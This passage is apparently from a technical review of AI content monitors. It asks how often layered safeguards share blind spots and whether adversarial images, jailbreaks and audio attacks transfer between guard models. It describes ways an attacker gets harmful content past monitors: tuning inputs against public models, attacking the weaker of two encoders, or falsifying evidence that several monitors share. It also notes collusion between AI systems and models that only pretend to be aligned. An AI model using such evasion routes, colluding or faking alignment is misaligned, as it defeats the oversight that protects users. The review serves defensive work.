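A second experiment suggested the opposite. Overall, better versions gained less from being combined, though the trend was not smooth. The experiment's 20 versions each ran on about 900,000 inputs under six conditions, some with simulated sensor faults. In the condition where single versions failed least, on 38 cases per million, voting only halved the failure rate. In another, where they failed on 6,387 cases per million, voting cut it by a factor of 64.

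Neither experiment was designed to answer this question. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the overlap can grow or shrink as versions improve, and that nobody can tell in advance which will happen. A developer choosing between adding a second monitor and improving the first therefore can't treat Hatton's conclusion as a general rule.

The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have since made it much cheaper to produce many versions of a program, and that people have started experimenting with this again. But these versions may also be more alike. Ghanem reports that two studies from 2026 repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents and found substantial joint failure.

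### Language models that give the same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for shared errors across more than 350 models. Using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, they counted how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
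|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of those on HELM agreed more often than random guessing would predict. Some of this agreement had an obvious cause, such as two models sharing a base model. But on HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, and the researchers knew of no public link between them.

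On Hugging Face, when two models were both wrong, they agreed about 8 percentage points more often if they had the same base architecture and about 7 points more often if they came from the same company. On HELM, the increase for models from the same company was only 2 points.

Accuracy had a larger effect on HELM. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by about 13 points on HELM and 5 points on Hugging Face, after allowing for the other factors. Two excellent monitors from different companies may therefore make fewer errors than two mediocre ones, but have a larger proportion of their errors in common. This resembles the second software experiment, in which better versions gained less from voting.

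These percentages do not measure r. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models agree when both are wrong. Such models can still disagree on a multiple-choice question, because it has several wrong answers. Two monitors that both miss a harmful item always agree, because the only wrong verdict is "safe", so the relevant measure for monitors is how often both are wrong on the same input. The results suggest that models share misconceptions, but they do not show how many harmful items two monitors would both miss.

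In another experiment, closer to monitoring, they used one model to mark other models' answers. The marker overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers it would have given itself. This was particularly noticeable for models from the marker's own company. A monitor from the same family as the model it protects might likewise accept harmful answers that both models wrongly classify as safe.

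They also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been independent. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so shared error may not explain the whole difference, but the result shows that 20 separate rankings can add little to one.

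### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven AI safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a weakly aligned chat model from 2023. An automated attacker tried to get harmful answers to 100 requests, adapting to each safeguard separately, and the researchers repeated every attack three times. They also took the 800 final prompts from one round of attacks and tested them against every safeguard.

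| Safeguard | Attack success | Blocked, of 800 shared prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 0 |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 0 |
| Probe of the model's early layers | 75% | 0 |
| Statistic that flags unusual text | 74% | 7 |
| Probe of the model's middle layers | 73% | 30 |
| Filter for text the model finds improbable | 72% | 0 |
| Vote over several altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 0 |
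| 8-billion-parameter guard model | 3% | 786 |

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal signals. The system prompt and the vote work by changing the answer, so they don't block anything.

Whether safeguards "fail together" can mean three different things, and Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each separately:

- whether an attacker who adapts to each safeguard can get the same requests past both
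- whether both safeguards miss the same prompt
- how often an attacker gets past all the safeguards working together.

The joint-miss formula applies only to prompts that both safeguards check. Two safeguards can be vulnerable to the same request without missing the same prompt, because an attacker might need a different prompt to get past each one.

#### Why no pair stood out

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared which requests got past each safeguard by correlating the results for all 21 pairs of safeguards. The 15 pairs without the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Correlations of about this size can arise without shared weaknesses in the safeguards. When the researchers ran the attack repeatedly against Vicuna with no safeguard, the results of two runs had an average correlation of 0.620.

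They used this figure as the null, the level a pair has to exceed before anyone can attribute its shared failures to the safeguards. Five pairs exceeded it, the highest by 0.026. The null varied from 0.56 to 0.66 between pairs of runs, and the 95% interval for a typical pair of safeguards was 0.34 wide, so a difference of 0.026 is too small to distinguish from noise.

The null was high because Vicuna answered some harmful requests much more readily than others. This is the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described, and it was present before anyone added a safeguard. When Alotaibi and Ahmed allowed for how often the unprotected model answered each request, the average correlation for those 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

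The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations of 0.11 or less. This is not good evidence that the monitors miss different inputs, because the guard missed so few. Attacks got past the guard 3% of the time and past the filter for improbable text 72% of the time. At those rates, the correlation between the two could hardly exceed the measured 0.11 even if the filter missed every attack that the guard missed.

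The comparison with the null shows that this experiment can't separate the effect of similar safeguards from the effect of easy requests, not that the safeguards failed independently. The intervals are also so wide that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between pairs. Shared misses do an operator the same damage whatever their cause, but the right remedy depends on the cause. If easy requests are the cause, replacing one weak safeguard with another will achieve little, while training the protected model to refuse those requests could help all the safeguards at once.

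#### Shared prompts and the complete stack

The early-layer probe and the filter for improbable text had a correlation of exactly 1 on the 800 shared prompts because neither blocked any of them. The correlation therefore does not prove that they share a blind spot. For this reason, Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the unprotected model in every such test, to reveal safeguards that do nothing.

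They then attacked several safeguards working together. The six safeguards other than the guard model let the attacker succeed on 57% of requests, which was better than the 65% that the best of the six allowed alone. But the results of attacking each safeguard separately had suggested that all six would fail together on only 47%, so an operator relying on those results would have overestimated the protection. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member. Adding the other six safeguards to the guard model changed attack success from 3.0% to 2.3%, a difference too small to be meaningful.

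Layering can still help despite these results, because a second safeguard adds some benefit whenever it blocks anything that the first lets through. Correlation reduces that benefit. Most of the safeguards in this experiment blocked almost nothing under attack, so stacking them could add little protection. The experiment also included only one strong monitor, so it didn't test two capable monitors built in different ways, which is the combination of most interest to an operator.

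The guard model had weaknesses that a second monitor might have covered. Against a different automated attacker, which made far fewer attempts, it let through 19% instead of 3%. No pair stood out from the null in that test either. On a second chat model, Llama 2, the null varied too much between runs, from 0.17 to 0.50, for a useful comparison.

### Committees of unlike models

A more direct way to test diversity is to compare a group of different monitors with copies of one. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this in *HeteroGuard*. They chose six general-purpose models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different family, and asked them to judge whether a chatbot's answer was harmful. They tested all 20 possible groups of three, with the majority deciding, and compared them with three copies of Llama 3.1 8B that used the same instructions and voting rule.

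The committees judged answers from five chatbots to 5,000 prompts. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, supplied the reference labels. The figures for unlike judges are medians over the 20 groups.

| Chatbot | Harm caught: unlike judges | Harm caught: copies | False alarms: unlike judges | False alarms: copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 43.6% | 49.6% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 41.4% | 51.4% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
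| phi-4 | 21.6% | 30.6% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5% | 37.9% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% | 36.6% | 12.9% | 4.8% |

Chen and colleagues see the clearest advantage for mixed committees of judges on the two GLM chatbots, where a larger share of the committees' flags was correct but they caught less of the harm. On the two Qwen chatbots, mixed committees caught more harm but raised more than twice as many false alarms. The typical mixed committee did not do better on both measures in any of the five cases. Much of the difference could therefore come from how readily the judges flag content, which a developer can also change in a single monitor by adjusting its threshold.

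Individual examples do show how a mixed committee can help. In one, phi-4 wrote a story about humiliating a boy, which the reference model labelled harmful. In a committee of three Llama copies, all three passed it. In a mixed committee, Llama passed it again, but the Qwen and Gemma judges flagged it.

The voting rule also limited the benefit of having diverse judges, because an answer that only one judge recognised as harmful still passed. Chen and colleagues suggest using the number of votes to set priorities, since answers with more votes were more likely to be harmful. They describe their system as a way to select content for further review, not a complete guardrail.

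Larger committees may not help much either. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) briefly reviews research on groups of language models. It describes a study by Turkmen and colleagues in which correlated errors limited the benefit of majority voting, and cites another which found that polling several models can reinforce a misconception they share.

### Shared assumptions

Methods that look very different can still depend on the same assumption. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined this possibility by assessing seven techniques for making AI systems behave safely against seven conditions in which each might fail, such as sudden jumps in capability, models that only pretend to share human goals, and collusion between AI systems.

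Three of the techniques need comparatively few resources and fit into the usual way of training language models: reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and the use of weaker models to supervise stronger ones. According to Dung and Mai, all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. For example, each depends on evaluating an answer being easier than producing it. Techniques that depart further from current practice share fewer of these weaknesses but need more resources.

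They found a more promising combination in AI debate, where two models argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which reads and alters a model's internal signals. Representation engineering could fail if a model only pretends to be aligned, but debate might expose the pretence. Representation engineering also works under several conditions that defeat debate, such as collusion between the debaters. The only condition that clearly threatens both is dangerous generalisation from a model's safety training.

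This applies Littlewood and Miller's idea to training methods by choosing a pair in which each method is strong where the other is weak. But the table of weaknesses rests on the judgement of Dung and Mai, who call their analysis exploratory, and it gives no probabilities. These techniques are also not content monitors.

### Shared evidence

Monitors can also fail together even when none of them reasons incorrectly. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) consider AI agents that vote on whether to allow a risky change to a computer system, such as deleting a copy of a database. If three models from three companies all read the same outdated status report, each may reasonably conclude that the deletion is safe. He and Yu write that the three votes amount to only "one epistemic witness".

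They propose counting the smallest number of underlying faults that could mislead enough agents to get an action approved. Suppose a deletion needs approval from three of five agents, and three of the five rely on the same report. The count is one, because a single bad report could mislead all three into approving the deletion. If every agent had its own source, the count would be three.

He and Yu prove that adding voters cannot raise this count if the number of approvals required stays the same, because extra voters only create more ways to reach that number. If any single monitor can block approval, however, each new monitor is one more that has to approve. Even then, if all the monitors depend on one source, falsifying that source may be enough to get past every one of them.

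Besides a faulty transcript, content monitors could share a caption written by another model, or a note stating that a user is a verified doctor. If the note is false, replacing one of the monitors with a different model would not correct it. Two copies of the same model given separate evidence might be safer in this respect than two different models given the same evidence, although the copies would still share errors of judgement. He and Yu support their argument with proofs and simulations, but do not measure how often shared evidence misleads real monitors.

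### Measuring a particular pair

A developer has to measure two monitors' joint miss rate, because neither theory nor the number of differences between the monitors can predict it. This requires running both monitors on the same set of harmful items and recording each verdict.

A moderate number of items is enough to detect strong overlap between weak monitors. If each misses 10% of 1,000 harmful items, both should miss about 10 of the same items if their misses are independent, and 55 if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. Ghanem proposes measuring this overlap by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected under independence, which gives 5.5 in the correlated case. A ratio below 1 would mean that the two monitors complement each other better than independent ones.

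It is much harder to show that a good pair is very reliable. According to Littlewood and colleagues, 99% confidence that a system fails on no more than one case in 1,000 requires about 4,600 tests without a failure, and one case in 10,000 requires about 46,000. Engineers completed a test of that larger size for Sizewell B's main protection system. An AI developer would need 46,000 different harmful items, all correctly labelled and representative of what users send, and the pair would have to catch every one.

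Even that result might not hold against an attacker who searches for inputs that both monitors miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore advise developers to name the attacker behind every estimate of diversity they report, and to treat an estimate from a weak attacker as an upper limit.

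## Whether attacks carry over between monitors and modalities

An attack transfers when an input tuned to get past one monitor also gets past another. Two monitors can also miss the same input by chance, but that isn't transfer, because nobody tuned the input to either of them. An attacker could download a public monitor, prepare inputs against it in private, and then use them on a product whose monitors they have never seen.

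Attacks might transfer between separate models, between the tasks or modalities of one model, or from the protected model to a monitor built on the same base. Evidence about one case does not settle the others. For example, almost no attacks might work on both of two unrelated monitors, while a single altered picture might defeat every function of a unified one.

Most measurements use pictures with small changes to their pixels. Researchers usually limit the change to 4, 8 or 16 of the 255 brightness steps in each colour (a limit of 4 is written 4/255), so that the picture looks much the same to a person.

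### Transfer between image monitors

The most direct evidence comes from *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), which tested four monitors for images and text, including Llama Guard, LLaVA Guard and Qwen Guard. The researchers altered safe pictures so that one target monitor would wrongly flag them. The attack worked on 75.6% to 85.9% of pictures with the target monitor, but on only 0.7% to 3.7% with each of the others. The researchers attribute the difference to the monitors' vision encoders, which turn a picture into numbers for the rest of the model to use.

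This is encouraging for overlapping designs, but the experiment measured false alarms, and attacks that make harmful pictures look safe might transfer more or less often. Whether low transfer helps also depends on the voting rule. Under a 1oo2 rule, an attacker must fool both monitors to get harmful content through, so low transfer makes the attack harder. But fooling either monitor is enough to get harmless pictures blocked, so adding a second one gives the attacker another target.

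### Changes to the input and changes inside the model

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation of why some attacks transfer and others do not. It compares two networks that give the same output for any given input but store information differently.

Network A turns an input *x* into a list of internal numbers φ(*x*), called its representation, and combines them using weights *w*:

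*f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*).

Network B stores the same information in a different form, Q⁻¹φ(*x*), where Q is an invertible matrix that reorders or mixes the entries of φ(*x*). B's weights are Qᵀ*w*. The two differences cancel, so B's output equals A's for every input.

If an attacker changes the input from *x* to *x* + *d*, both outputs change by the same amount because the networks compute the same function, so the attack transfers perfectly. If the attacker could instead add *d* to each network's representation, A's output would change by *w* · *d* and B's by *w* · (Q*d*). These changes are equal for every *d* only if *w*ᵀQ = *w*ᵀ, meaning the two representations must line up in the direction that affects the output.

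For example, suppose network A stores two numbers as (*a*, *b*) and outputs the first, while network B stores them as (*b*, *a*) and outputs the second. Both networks output *a*. Adding 1 to the first stored number raises A's output by 1 but has no effect on B's.

Representations in real models contain thousands of numbers, which makes accidental alignment very unlikely. Gupta and colleagues consider the case where Q is a random rotation or reflection and *d* is the most damaging change to A of a given size. With *H* numbers in the representation, the size of the effect on B averages about √(2/(π*H*)) of the effect on A, and half the time the effect is in the opposite direction. For *H* = 4,096, the average is about 1.2%, and the chance that B's output changes by at least a tenth as much as A's, in either direction, is less than one in 300 million.

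Experiments gave a similar result, even though two real networks never compute exactly the same function and differ by more than a rotation. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Pictures altered to fool some of the classifiers fooled the others about as often, or slightly less often. Alterations to the internal layers mostly failed on the others, except occasionally at the first layer, where the networks had probably diverged least.

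### Why a 2024 study found almost no transfer

Text attacks often transfer between language models, and altered pictures often transfer between image classifiers. But in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) found almost no transfer among more than 40 models that accept both pictures and text. An altered picture always made the attacked model comply with harmful requests but had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same vision encoder or language model.

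According to the two-network argument, this result comes from how these models process pictures. A vision encoder turns the picture into numbers, and a small connector converts those numbers into a form that the language model accepts. The language model receives text directly but receives a picture only as these converted numbers, so altering the picture acts like changing the model's internal numbers. Each vision-language model learns its own connector, and Gupta and colleagues found that no two of the models they compared represented pictures similarly just after the connector.

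They tested this explanation in two ways. Text attacks prepared against two of 16 vision-language models worked on up to 100% of requests to some of the other 14 models but failed completely on others. Transfer seemed stronger between models that shared a language model, while sharing a vision component made little difference. In the second test, they applied image attacks directly to the connector's output. These attacks transferred, which suggests that differences between connectors had been blocking transfer.

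Schaeffer and colleagues found that attacks transferred only between nearly identical models, and only partially. The percentages below are scores from another AI model, Claude 3 Opus, for how harmful and useful the answers were.

| Model that received the altered picture | Score without the attack | Score with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked model | – | about 87.5% |
| Same starting point, additional training data | about 15% | 40% to 60% |
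| The attacked model after three times as much training | about 30% | about 40% |
| Same starting point, different sequence of training stages | – | no transfer |

Using different monitors gives much less protection against an attacker who has copies of all of them. When Schaeffer and colleagues optimised one image against eight models at once, it defeated all eight, in about as many steps as an attack on one model. The image still failed against models outside the group. Combining two different monitors therefore helps most when the attacker has no access to at least one of them. An operator who runs two public models and discloses which ones loses much of this benefit.

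The protection may also shrink over time. Gupta and colleagues cite research suggesting that large models' representations are becoming more similar, which would let more attacks transfer. They did not test models that process pictures and text together from the first layer, without a separate connector. Schaeffer and colleagues report that serious efforts to find transferable image attacks mostly failed, but they do not claim such attacks are impossible.

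### Shared vision encoders

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) compared the effects of sharing an encoder and sharing a language model. They built versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, with the same language model but different vision encoders. One used CLIP, a widely used ordinary encoder. Another used FARE, a version of CLIP hardened by training it on altered pictures so that it resists them. Two more used AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, larger hardened encoders from another family.

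The table shows how accurately each version answered questions about pictures altered by up to 8/255.

| Attack prepared against | CLIP | FARE | AdvXL-H | AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.7% | 66.7% | 66.4% | 68.0% |
| CLIP version | 32.8% | 66.3% | 65.8% | 67.7% |
| FARE version | 44.5% | 22.6% | 65.7% | 66.5% |
| AdvXL-H version | 73.5% | 62.6% | 30.4% | 62.4% |
| AdvXL-G version | 70.9% | 63.4% | 60.6% | 35.3% |

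An attack on the CLIP version reduced its accuracy by 43 points but lowered that of the other three by less than one point each, so the shared language model hardly helped the attack transfer. Malik and colleagues conclude that transfer depends mainly on the vision encoder. They also describe transfer within each family of encoders as strong, but in their results only attacks transferred from FARE to CLIP had a large effect. Attacks made on one AdvXL version lowered the other's accuracy by about six points, compared with 33 to 36 points for direct attacks.

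Other results from the same experiments suggest that the weakness lies mostly in the encoder. Under a stronger attack, the CLIP version's average accuracy on questions about pictures fell to zero. Training the connector and language model to resist attacks left it at zero. Replacing CLIP with a hardened encoder raised it to 25.9%, and adding the same training then raised it to 30.2%.

This seems to conflict with the 2024 study, in which sharing an encoder made no difference. The conflict may partly arise because the two studies counted success differently. Schaeffer and colleagues required the altered picture to produce detailed harmful answers, while Malik and colleagues counted any loss of accuracy, which is easier to cause. Attacks on monitors fall between these two in difficulty. An attacker needs only a wrong verdict to get a harmful picture through, but making a weapon look harmless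 is probably harder than making one breed of dog look like another.

Malik and colleagues also put two encoders inside one model. With pictures altered by up to 4/255, the model averaged 41.3% on three sets of questions with AdvXL-G alone and 18.5% with CLIP alone. With both encoders it averaged 17.9%, so the stronger encoder gave no protection. A unified monitor with two encoders makes one decision from both outputs, so an attacker can corrupt that decision through the weaker encoder. In a 1oo2 arrangement, each encoder would instead belong to a separate monitor and either monitor could block, so defeating the weaker one would not be enough.

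### Defences hardened in similar ways

Hardening can make models more alike. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attack on one hardened defence also works on others of the same kind. The study used only pictures that every system had handled correctly before the attack, and its main tests limited changes to the pictures to 4/255.

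The most serious results concern purification, in which a program cleans each picture before it reaches a classifier. The researchers tested eight purifiers that used filtering, compression or diffusion, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it. An attack designed without purification in mind fooled the systems about 16% of the time on average. An attack designed against a ninth purifier, without access to the eight, fooled them 58.0% to 96.2% of the time.

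The published average failure rate of 80.4% includes the classifier with no purifier, which failed 87.6% of the time. Without it, the average for the eight purifiers is 79.5%. All the systems used the same classifier, so they had more in common than their method of defence. Wang, Zheng and colleagues reply that a shared classifier does not guarantee that attacks transfer. For example, attacks prepared against simple filters got past four of the five diffusion purifiers only 7% to 16% of the time.

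Transfer was much weaker between hardened classifiers that did not use purifiers. Among four such classifiers with different architectures, transferred attacks worked 5.8% of the time on average, compared with 14% to 42% for direct attacks. Transfer was also weak between an ordinary and a hardened classifier with the same architecture, where the simplest attack transferred 0.4% of the time in one direction and 5.6% in the other.

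The same pattern appeared when the researchers changed only the vision encoder in a vision-language model:

| Attack prepared against | Used on | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | The same encoder | 35.0% |
| A hardened encoder | The same encoder | 12.8% to 13.8% |
| Ordinary CLIP | A hardened encoder | 0% to 0.6% |
| A hardened encoder | Ordinary CLIP | 0.8% to 2.4% |
| A hardened encoder | Another hardened encoder | 6.0% to 11.8% |

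Hardening cut the success of direct attacks by more than half. But attacks designed for one hardened encoder then succeeded on another 43% to 91% as often as direct attacks on it. Fewer attacks might therefore work on both monitors in a pair if one used an ordinary encoder and the other a hardened one than if both used hardened encoders, although the ordinary encoder would be easier to attack directly.

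Malik and colleagues found that an attack on the FARE version sharply reduced the CLIP version's accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the 2.4% limit on transfer from hardened encoders to CLIP. The two studies used different attacks and training methods, so an operator cannot assume that either result holds for another pair of encoders.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also limit their conclusions to defences meant to give the correct answer on altered inputs. They write that a detector that rejects suspicious inputs "behaves like an additional standard binary classifier", and they do not expect it to cause transfer in the same way. Safety monitors are closer to detectors than to purifiers, so the 80.4% is not an estimate for two monitors. The finding is more relevant if a developer hardens both monitors' encoders by the same method or puts similar image purifiers in front of both monitors.

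### Several tasks inside one model

An attacker may be able to disrupt several functions of a unified model with one input. *One Object, Multiple Lies* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three vision-language models that each perform four tasks: captioning a picture, detecting objects, naming the object in a marked region, and locating a named object. Changing each pixel value by at most 16/255 of its range had to make the model mistake one object for another, such as a cat for a dog, in all four tasks.

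The last column multiplies the success rates for the four separate tasks, which gives the rate to expect if the tasks failed independently.

| Model | All four tasks fooled | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| OFA | 28.6% | 2.3% |
| Unified-IO 2 | 48.5% | 12.7% |
| Florence-2 | 47.1% | 23.8% |

The tasks failed together two to twelve times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. Some of this is expected because the researchers designed the attack to work on every task, and some objects are probably easier to disguise than others. Attacks designed for a single task transferred less well. On Florence-2, an alteration designed for captioning succeeded in 93.5% of cases on that task but in only 24% to 35% on each of the others. It succeeded on all four tasks together in 21.3% of cases.

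If monitors behave similarly, a developer who saves computing by sharing components between specialised monitors could lose the benefit of having them. Suppose that separate classifiers for weapons, violence and sexual content all use one vision encoder. An altered picture that misleads the encoder could defeat several of them at once, even though they have different training and policies. A monitor such as OMNIGUARD also produces its label and written explanation with the same model, so a reassuring explanation is not independent evidence that the label is right.

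### From one modality to another

All four of these tasks used pictures. *The Alignment Curse* (2026) reports that jailbreaks can carry over from text to sound inside omni-modal models, and links this to how similarly a model represents written and spoken language. Zhu and colleagues found that safety training in one modality helps in others, which suggests that the same similarity could help defenders. *The Alignment Curse* gives a mathematical version of this argument.

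Suppose that a model gives unsafe responses to at most a share ε of written attacks. Let δ be an upper limit on the difference between the model's distributions for audio and for text, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The share of unsafe responses to the spoken attacks is then at most

ε + √(δ/2).

If ε is 2% and δ is 0.0002, the limit is 3%. If δ is 0.02, which is still small, the limit rises to 12%. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the model represents speech and text almost identically. The researchers did not test the guarantee. It also does not cover attacks that alter the sound so that the model no longer represents it like the matching text.

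Separate monitors do not necessarily prevent attacks from carrying over between modalities. If an audio monitor transcribes speech and sends the words to a text monitor, a misleading sentence that gets past the text monitor in writing will probably also get past it when spoken.

There is little evidence on audio and video. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) compares 65 studies. Of these, 58 involved images or video, but only nine involved audio and only four specifically targeted video. The paper also notes that encoders often inherit weaknesses from the models they are built on. Two specialised monitors built on the same encoder would often share weaknesses for the same reason.

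None of these experiments measured transfer on a monitor that covers text, images, audio and video. Zhu and colleagues tested OMNIGUARD on 15 benchmarks, including some collections of jailbreaks, but a fixed collection does not show how well an attack tuned to one modality works in another. Applying the vision-language model results to omni-modal monitors is therefore an inference, which is reasonable where the monitor uses a similar encoder and connector but much weaker for audio.

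### From the protected model to its monitor

A monitor may also share a base model with the model it protects, as OMNIGUARD would if an operator used it to monitor Qwen2.5-Omni. An attacker could then develop an input using the protected model and hope that it also misleads the monitor.

Gupta and colleagues give some reason for concern. They further trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three different datasets and saved it at several stages, which produced 13 related models including the original. Attacks on internal representations consistently transferred between these models, although they hardly ever transferred between independently developed ones. Many worked as well on a related model as on the one they were developed on. The average similarity between the internal representations of any two of the 13 models was above 0.9, where 1 means they point in the same direction,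 compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

Those models had at most 800 steps of further training, though, and all were still general assistants. A monitor usually has more training and a different task. In the 2024 study, transfer fell as training continued, even when the task stayed the same. The input also has to make the protected model produce something harmful and make the monitor classify it as safe. Success at the first does not guarantee the second, just as an alteration prepared for captioning often failed on other tasks. But if both models are public, an attacker can prepare an input against both together without relying on transfer.

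A monitor such as PGuard, which reads the protected model's internal signals, is the most exposed because anything that distorts those signals could mislead it. A separate monitor that reads only the protected model's written answer is less exposed to altered pictures because it never receives them. To defeat it, an attacker would have to make the protected model write an answer whose wording also misleads the monitor.

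### Which shared parts matter most

For attacks that use altered pictures, it matters most that the monitors have different vision encoders and connectors, and much less whether they share a language model. For attacks that depend on wording, the language model probably matters more than the other two parts, because text reaches it directly and text attacks seemed to transfer better between models that shared one. Monitors hardened by similar methods can also share weaknesses, though the evidence for this is strong only for purifiers.

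An operator choosing two image monitors should therefore compare their vision encoders as well as their language models. Llama Guard's name, for instance, refers only to its language model family. Keeping at least one monitor private would also help, as long as it isn't a lightly modified version of a public one.

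## Whether one model detects as much as the specialists

Specialised monitors would have a strong case if each caught more harm in its own modality than a unified monitor does. The table compares published scores. The scores for text, for Llama Guard 4 and for GuardReasoner-VL come from *GuardReasoner-Omni*, and those for LlavaGuard come from Zhu and colleagues. Chen, Pinto and colleagues (2025), who developed the video specialist SafeWatch, report its scores in *SAFEWATCH*. The unified monitor is OMNIGUARD in the two LlavaGuard rows and GuardReasoner-Omni in the others.

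| Test | Measure | Specialist | Unified, 3B | Unified, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: users' requests, 9 test sets | F1 | Qwen3Guard, 84.3 | 83.8 | 82.0 |
| Text: models' answers, 5 test sets | F1 | Qwen3Guard, 78.8 | 75.3 | 75.0 |
| Images, some with text: 5 test sets | F1 | Llama Guard 4, 38.8 | 91.9 | 92.4 |
| The same 5 test sets | F1 | GuardReasoner-VL, 76.1 | 91.9 | 92.4 |
| Images: 3 test sets | F1 | LlavaGuard, 70.9 | 75.2 | 74.9 |
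| Images: LlavaGuard's own test set | F1 | LlavaGuard, 79.6 | 73.9 | 73.5 |
| Video: UCF-Crime | Accuracy | SafeWatch, 96.4 | 89.7 | 89.7 |
| Video: XD-Violence | Accuracy | SafeWatch, 93.8 | 94.0 | 94.9 |
| Video: FVC | Accuracy | SafeWatch, 79.8 | 62.4 | 57.4 |

Audio is missing because nobody has published a comparison of unified and specialised monitors for it. For audio, both teams compared their unified monitors only with general models, and AudioGuard's developers also compared AudioGuard only with general models.

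The two designs perform almost equally well on text. Qwen3Guard labels content as safe, controversial or unsafe, and the operator decides whether to count "controversial" as harmful (the strict setting) or not (the lenient one). The table shows the best setting for each task, which is lenient for requests and strict for answers. With the 4-billion-parameter version fixed on the lenient setting, Qwen3Guard leads the smaller unified monitor by less than a point on both tasks. The averages give larger test sets more weight, and one set, ToxicChat, supplies 41% of the requests. If all nine sets counted equally, the smaller unified monitor would lead 89.7 to 89.3.

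The large gap between Llama Guard 4 and GuardReasoner-Omni on images is misleading, because Llama Guard 4 checks text, or text together with images, and did worst on pictures without text. Its F1 was 3.9% on LlavaGuard's pictures but 48.6% on one set of image-text pairs. Accuracy alone can also hide a monitor's failure to detect harmful pictures. Llama Guard 4's predecessor, Llama Guard 3 Vision, labelled every picture safe in Zhu and colleagues' tests but still averaged 64.2% accuracy, because most of the pictures were harmless.

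GuardReasoner-VL, which checks text and images, is a stronger competitor. It trails the unified monitor, GuardReasoner-Omni, by 16 points, mostly because of image-text pairs. Almost half of the test items come from SPA-VL, a collection of such pairs that also supplied some of GuardReasoner-Omni's training examples. On the three sets of pictures without text, the larger unified monitor leads by only 78.2 to 75.6, and it loses on one of them, VLGuard. Overlap with the training data does not explain the whole lead, because the unified monitor also scored 92.6% against 74.4% on HoliSafe, a set of pairs that is not among its training sources.

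LlavaGuard beat OMNIGUARD by about six points on LlavaGuard's own test set but lost by about nine on each of the other two test sets. A monitor trained to apply one policy should do well on a test that uses the same policy.

The video scores favour the specialist, SafeWatch, but they come from different tests. GuardReasoner-Omni reports SafeWatch's published scores because SafeWatch could not be run for the comparison. GuardReasoner-Omni's own test used 290 videos from UCF-Crime. SafeWatch's 96.4% cannot come from the same 290 videos, since 279 correct answers would give 96.2% and 280 would give 96.6%. SafeWatch's test also seems to have had a smaller share of harmless videos. GuardReasoner-Omni's scores imply that at least 45% of its UCF-Crime videos were harmless, so a monitor that passed everything would have scored at least 45%. Three weak monitors scored only 12% to 16% in SafeWatch's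 test, which suggests that few of its videos were harmless. SafeWatch's high score therefore shows little about how often it flags harmless videos.

FVC consists of user-made videos that fact-checkers either verified or debunked. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor can't check the facts and has to rely on cues in the video. GuardReasoner-Omni also trained on the other two collections but not on FVC, so its poor result on FVC could also be due to unfamiliar material.

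GuardReasoner-Omni did test another video specialist, HolmesVAU, on the paper's own test sets. The larger unified monitor beat it by 7 points of F1 on UCF-Crime and 6 on FVC, and tied on XD-Violence, but HolmesVAU has only 2 billion parameters.

### Why these scores do not settle the matter

SafeWatch and the unified monitor, GuardReasoner-Omni, differ in training data as well as in the number of modalities they cover. The difference in data could easily account for the gap between their scores, which is at most 22 points. Chen and colleagues assembled 2 million videos for SafeWatch, whereas GuardReasoner-Omni had 181,000 training samples for all four modalities. SafeWatch was trained from a general model, InternVL2-8B, which scored only 16.4%, 22.6% and 24.2% on the three video collections, and training raised those scores by 56 to 80 points.

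SafeWatch also divides each video into events and examines a frame from each, because evenly spaced frames can miss a brief violation. Only video monitoring needs this step, so it could be a benefit of specialisation, but a developer could add it to a unified monitor.

Each team also tested its own system and chose which models to compare it with. Zhu and colleagues reported an average text F1 of 77.2% for OMNIGUARD, five points above the best text specialist they tested. They did not test Qwen3Guard, the specialist that narrowly beat GuardReasoner-Omni. For video and audio, they compared OMNIGUARD only with general models.

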